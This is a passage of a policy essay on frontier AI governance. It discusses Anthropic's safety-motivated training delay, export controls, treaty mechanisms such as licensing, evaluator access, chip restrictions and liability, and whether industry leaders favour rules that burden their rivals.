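Anthropic's delay was different because no incident had forced it. To improve security and alignment, it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay therefore went further than the weakened February policy required.

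But METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. The delay also covers only one stage of training. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after a record stock market listing. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to regard the delay as a serious loss.

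The US government has also shown that it can already act against a developer when it wants to. In summer 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the company had to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026).

### How a treaty would reach the companies

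Licensing would be the most direct way to apply a treaty to companies. The United States already applies IAEA safeguards to private nuclear operators through Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules that license holders must follow. An AI license could likewise require a developer to stay within a compute cap, admit evaluators and wait before using a new model for research. Congress would have to pass a law first, since American courts often decline to enforce a treaty directly, as they did with Article VI of the NPT.

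The law would have to define evaluators' access precisely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access of employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also argues that a developer could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. The evaluators are also private American groups with no duty to report to foreign governments. A treaty could require that an international agency receive their reports on incidents that might affect other countries.

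A government could also restrict the supply of chips by forbidding Nvidia and cloud-computing companies to serve any developer without a licence. This would affect even companies that had signed no pledge, but not the chips that developers already own. Export controls can work quickly, as Anthropic found in the summer, but their purpose is to keep American technology from foreigners, and no other country could ask Washington to use them on its behalf.

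Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every safety rule. A foreign victim would then have to prove negligence in an opaque system. Treaties on nuclear accidents are stricter, requiring the plant's operator to pay without proof of fault, up to a limit, and to carry insurance. An AI treaty could adopt that rule for the most serious accidents. For others, it could let courts treat a breach of the agreed standards as negligence and give foreign victims access to courts in the developer's country.

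### Whether the leaders want rules that burden their rivals

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. If every company slows equally, the leader stays ahead. Other critics say tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards.

The charge of self-interest is strongest on chips. Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and to block China's remote access to data centres (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). He also wants a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. These measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and burden Anthropic very little, so he has a commercial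 reason to favour them, though he may still be right that they are needed for safety.

Compliance costs can also protect large companies. Audits and paperwork costing $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million, but only about 0.03% of the $70 billion that OpenAI reportedly earns. A law can avoid this by exempting smaller developers, as California's does for most of its duties. OpenAI proposed such an exemption in 2023. Willison quotes a statement that Anthropic has never called for a ban on models with published weights.

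Several of the proposed rules, such as a capability limit, would restrict the leading companies first. A 60- to 90-day wait would also reduce the lead of the company with the best model if followers were still catching up. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stronger laws. A company that only wanted protection from its rivals would be unlikely to take these positions.

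However, a chief executive's public essays are an incomplete guide to what the company asks for in private, and a treaty negotiator would learn more from the laws it drafts. In the autumn, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, judged the bill similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker, and found the company's first explanations unconvincing.

Amodei's plan for China also resembles the part of the nuclear bargain that non-nuclear states disliked most. He would seek Beijing's cooperation on safety while denying Chinese companies the advanced chips they need to catch up. China would accept limits on its most capable AI without getting those chips in return, whereas the NPT promised states that gave up nuclear weapons a share of peaceful nuclear technology.
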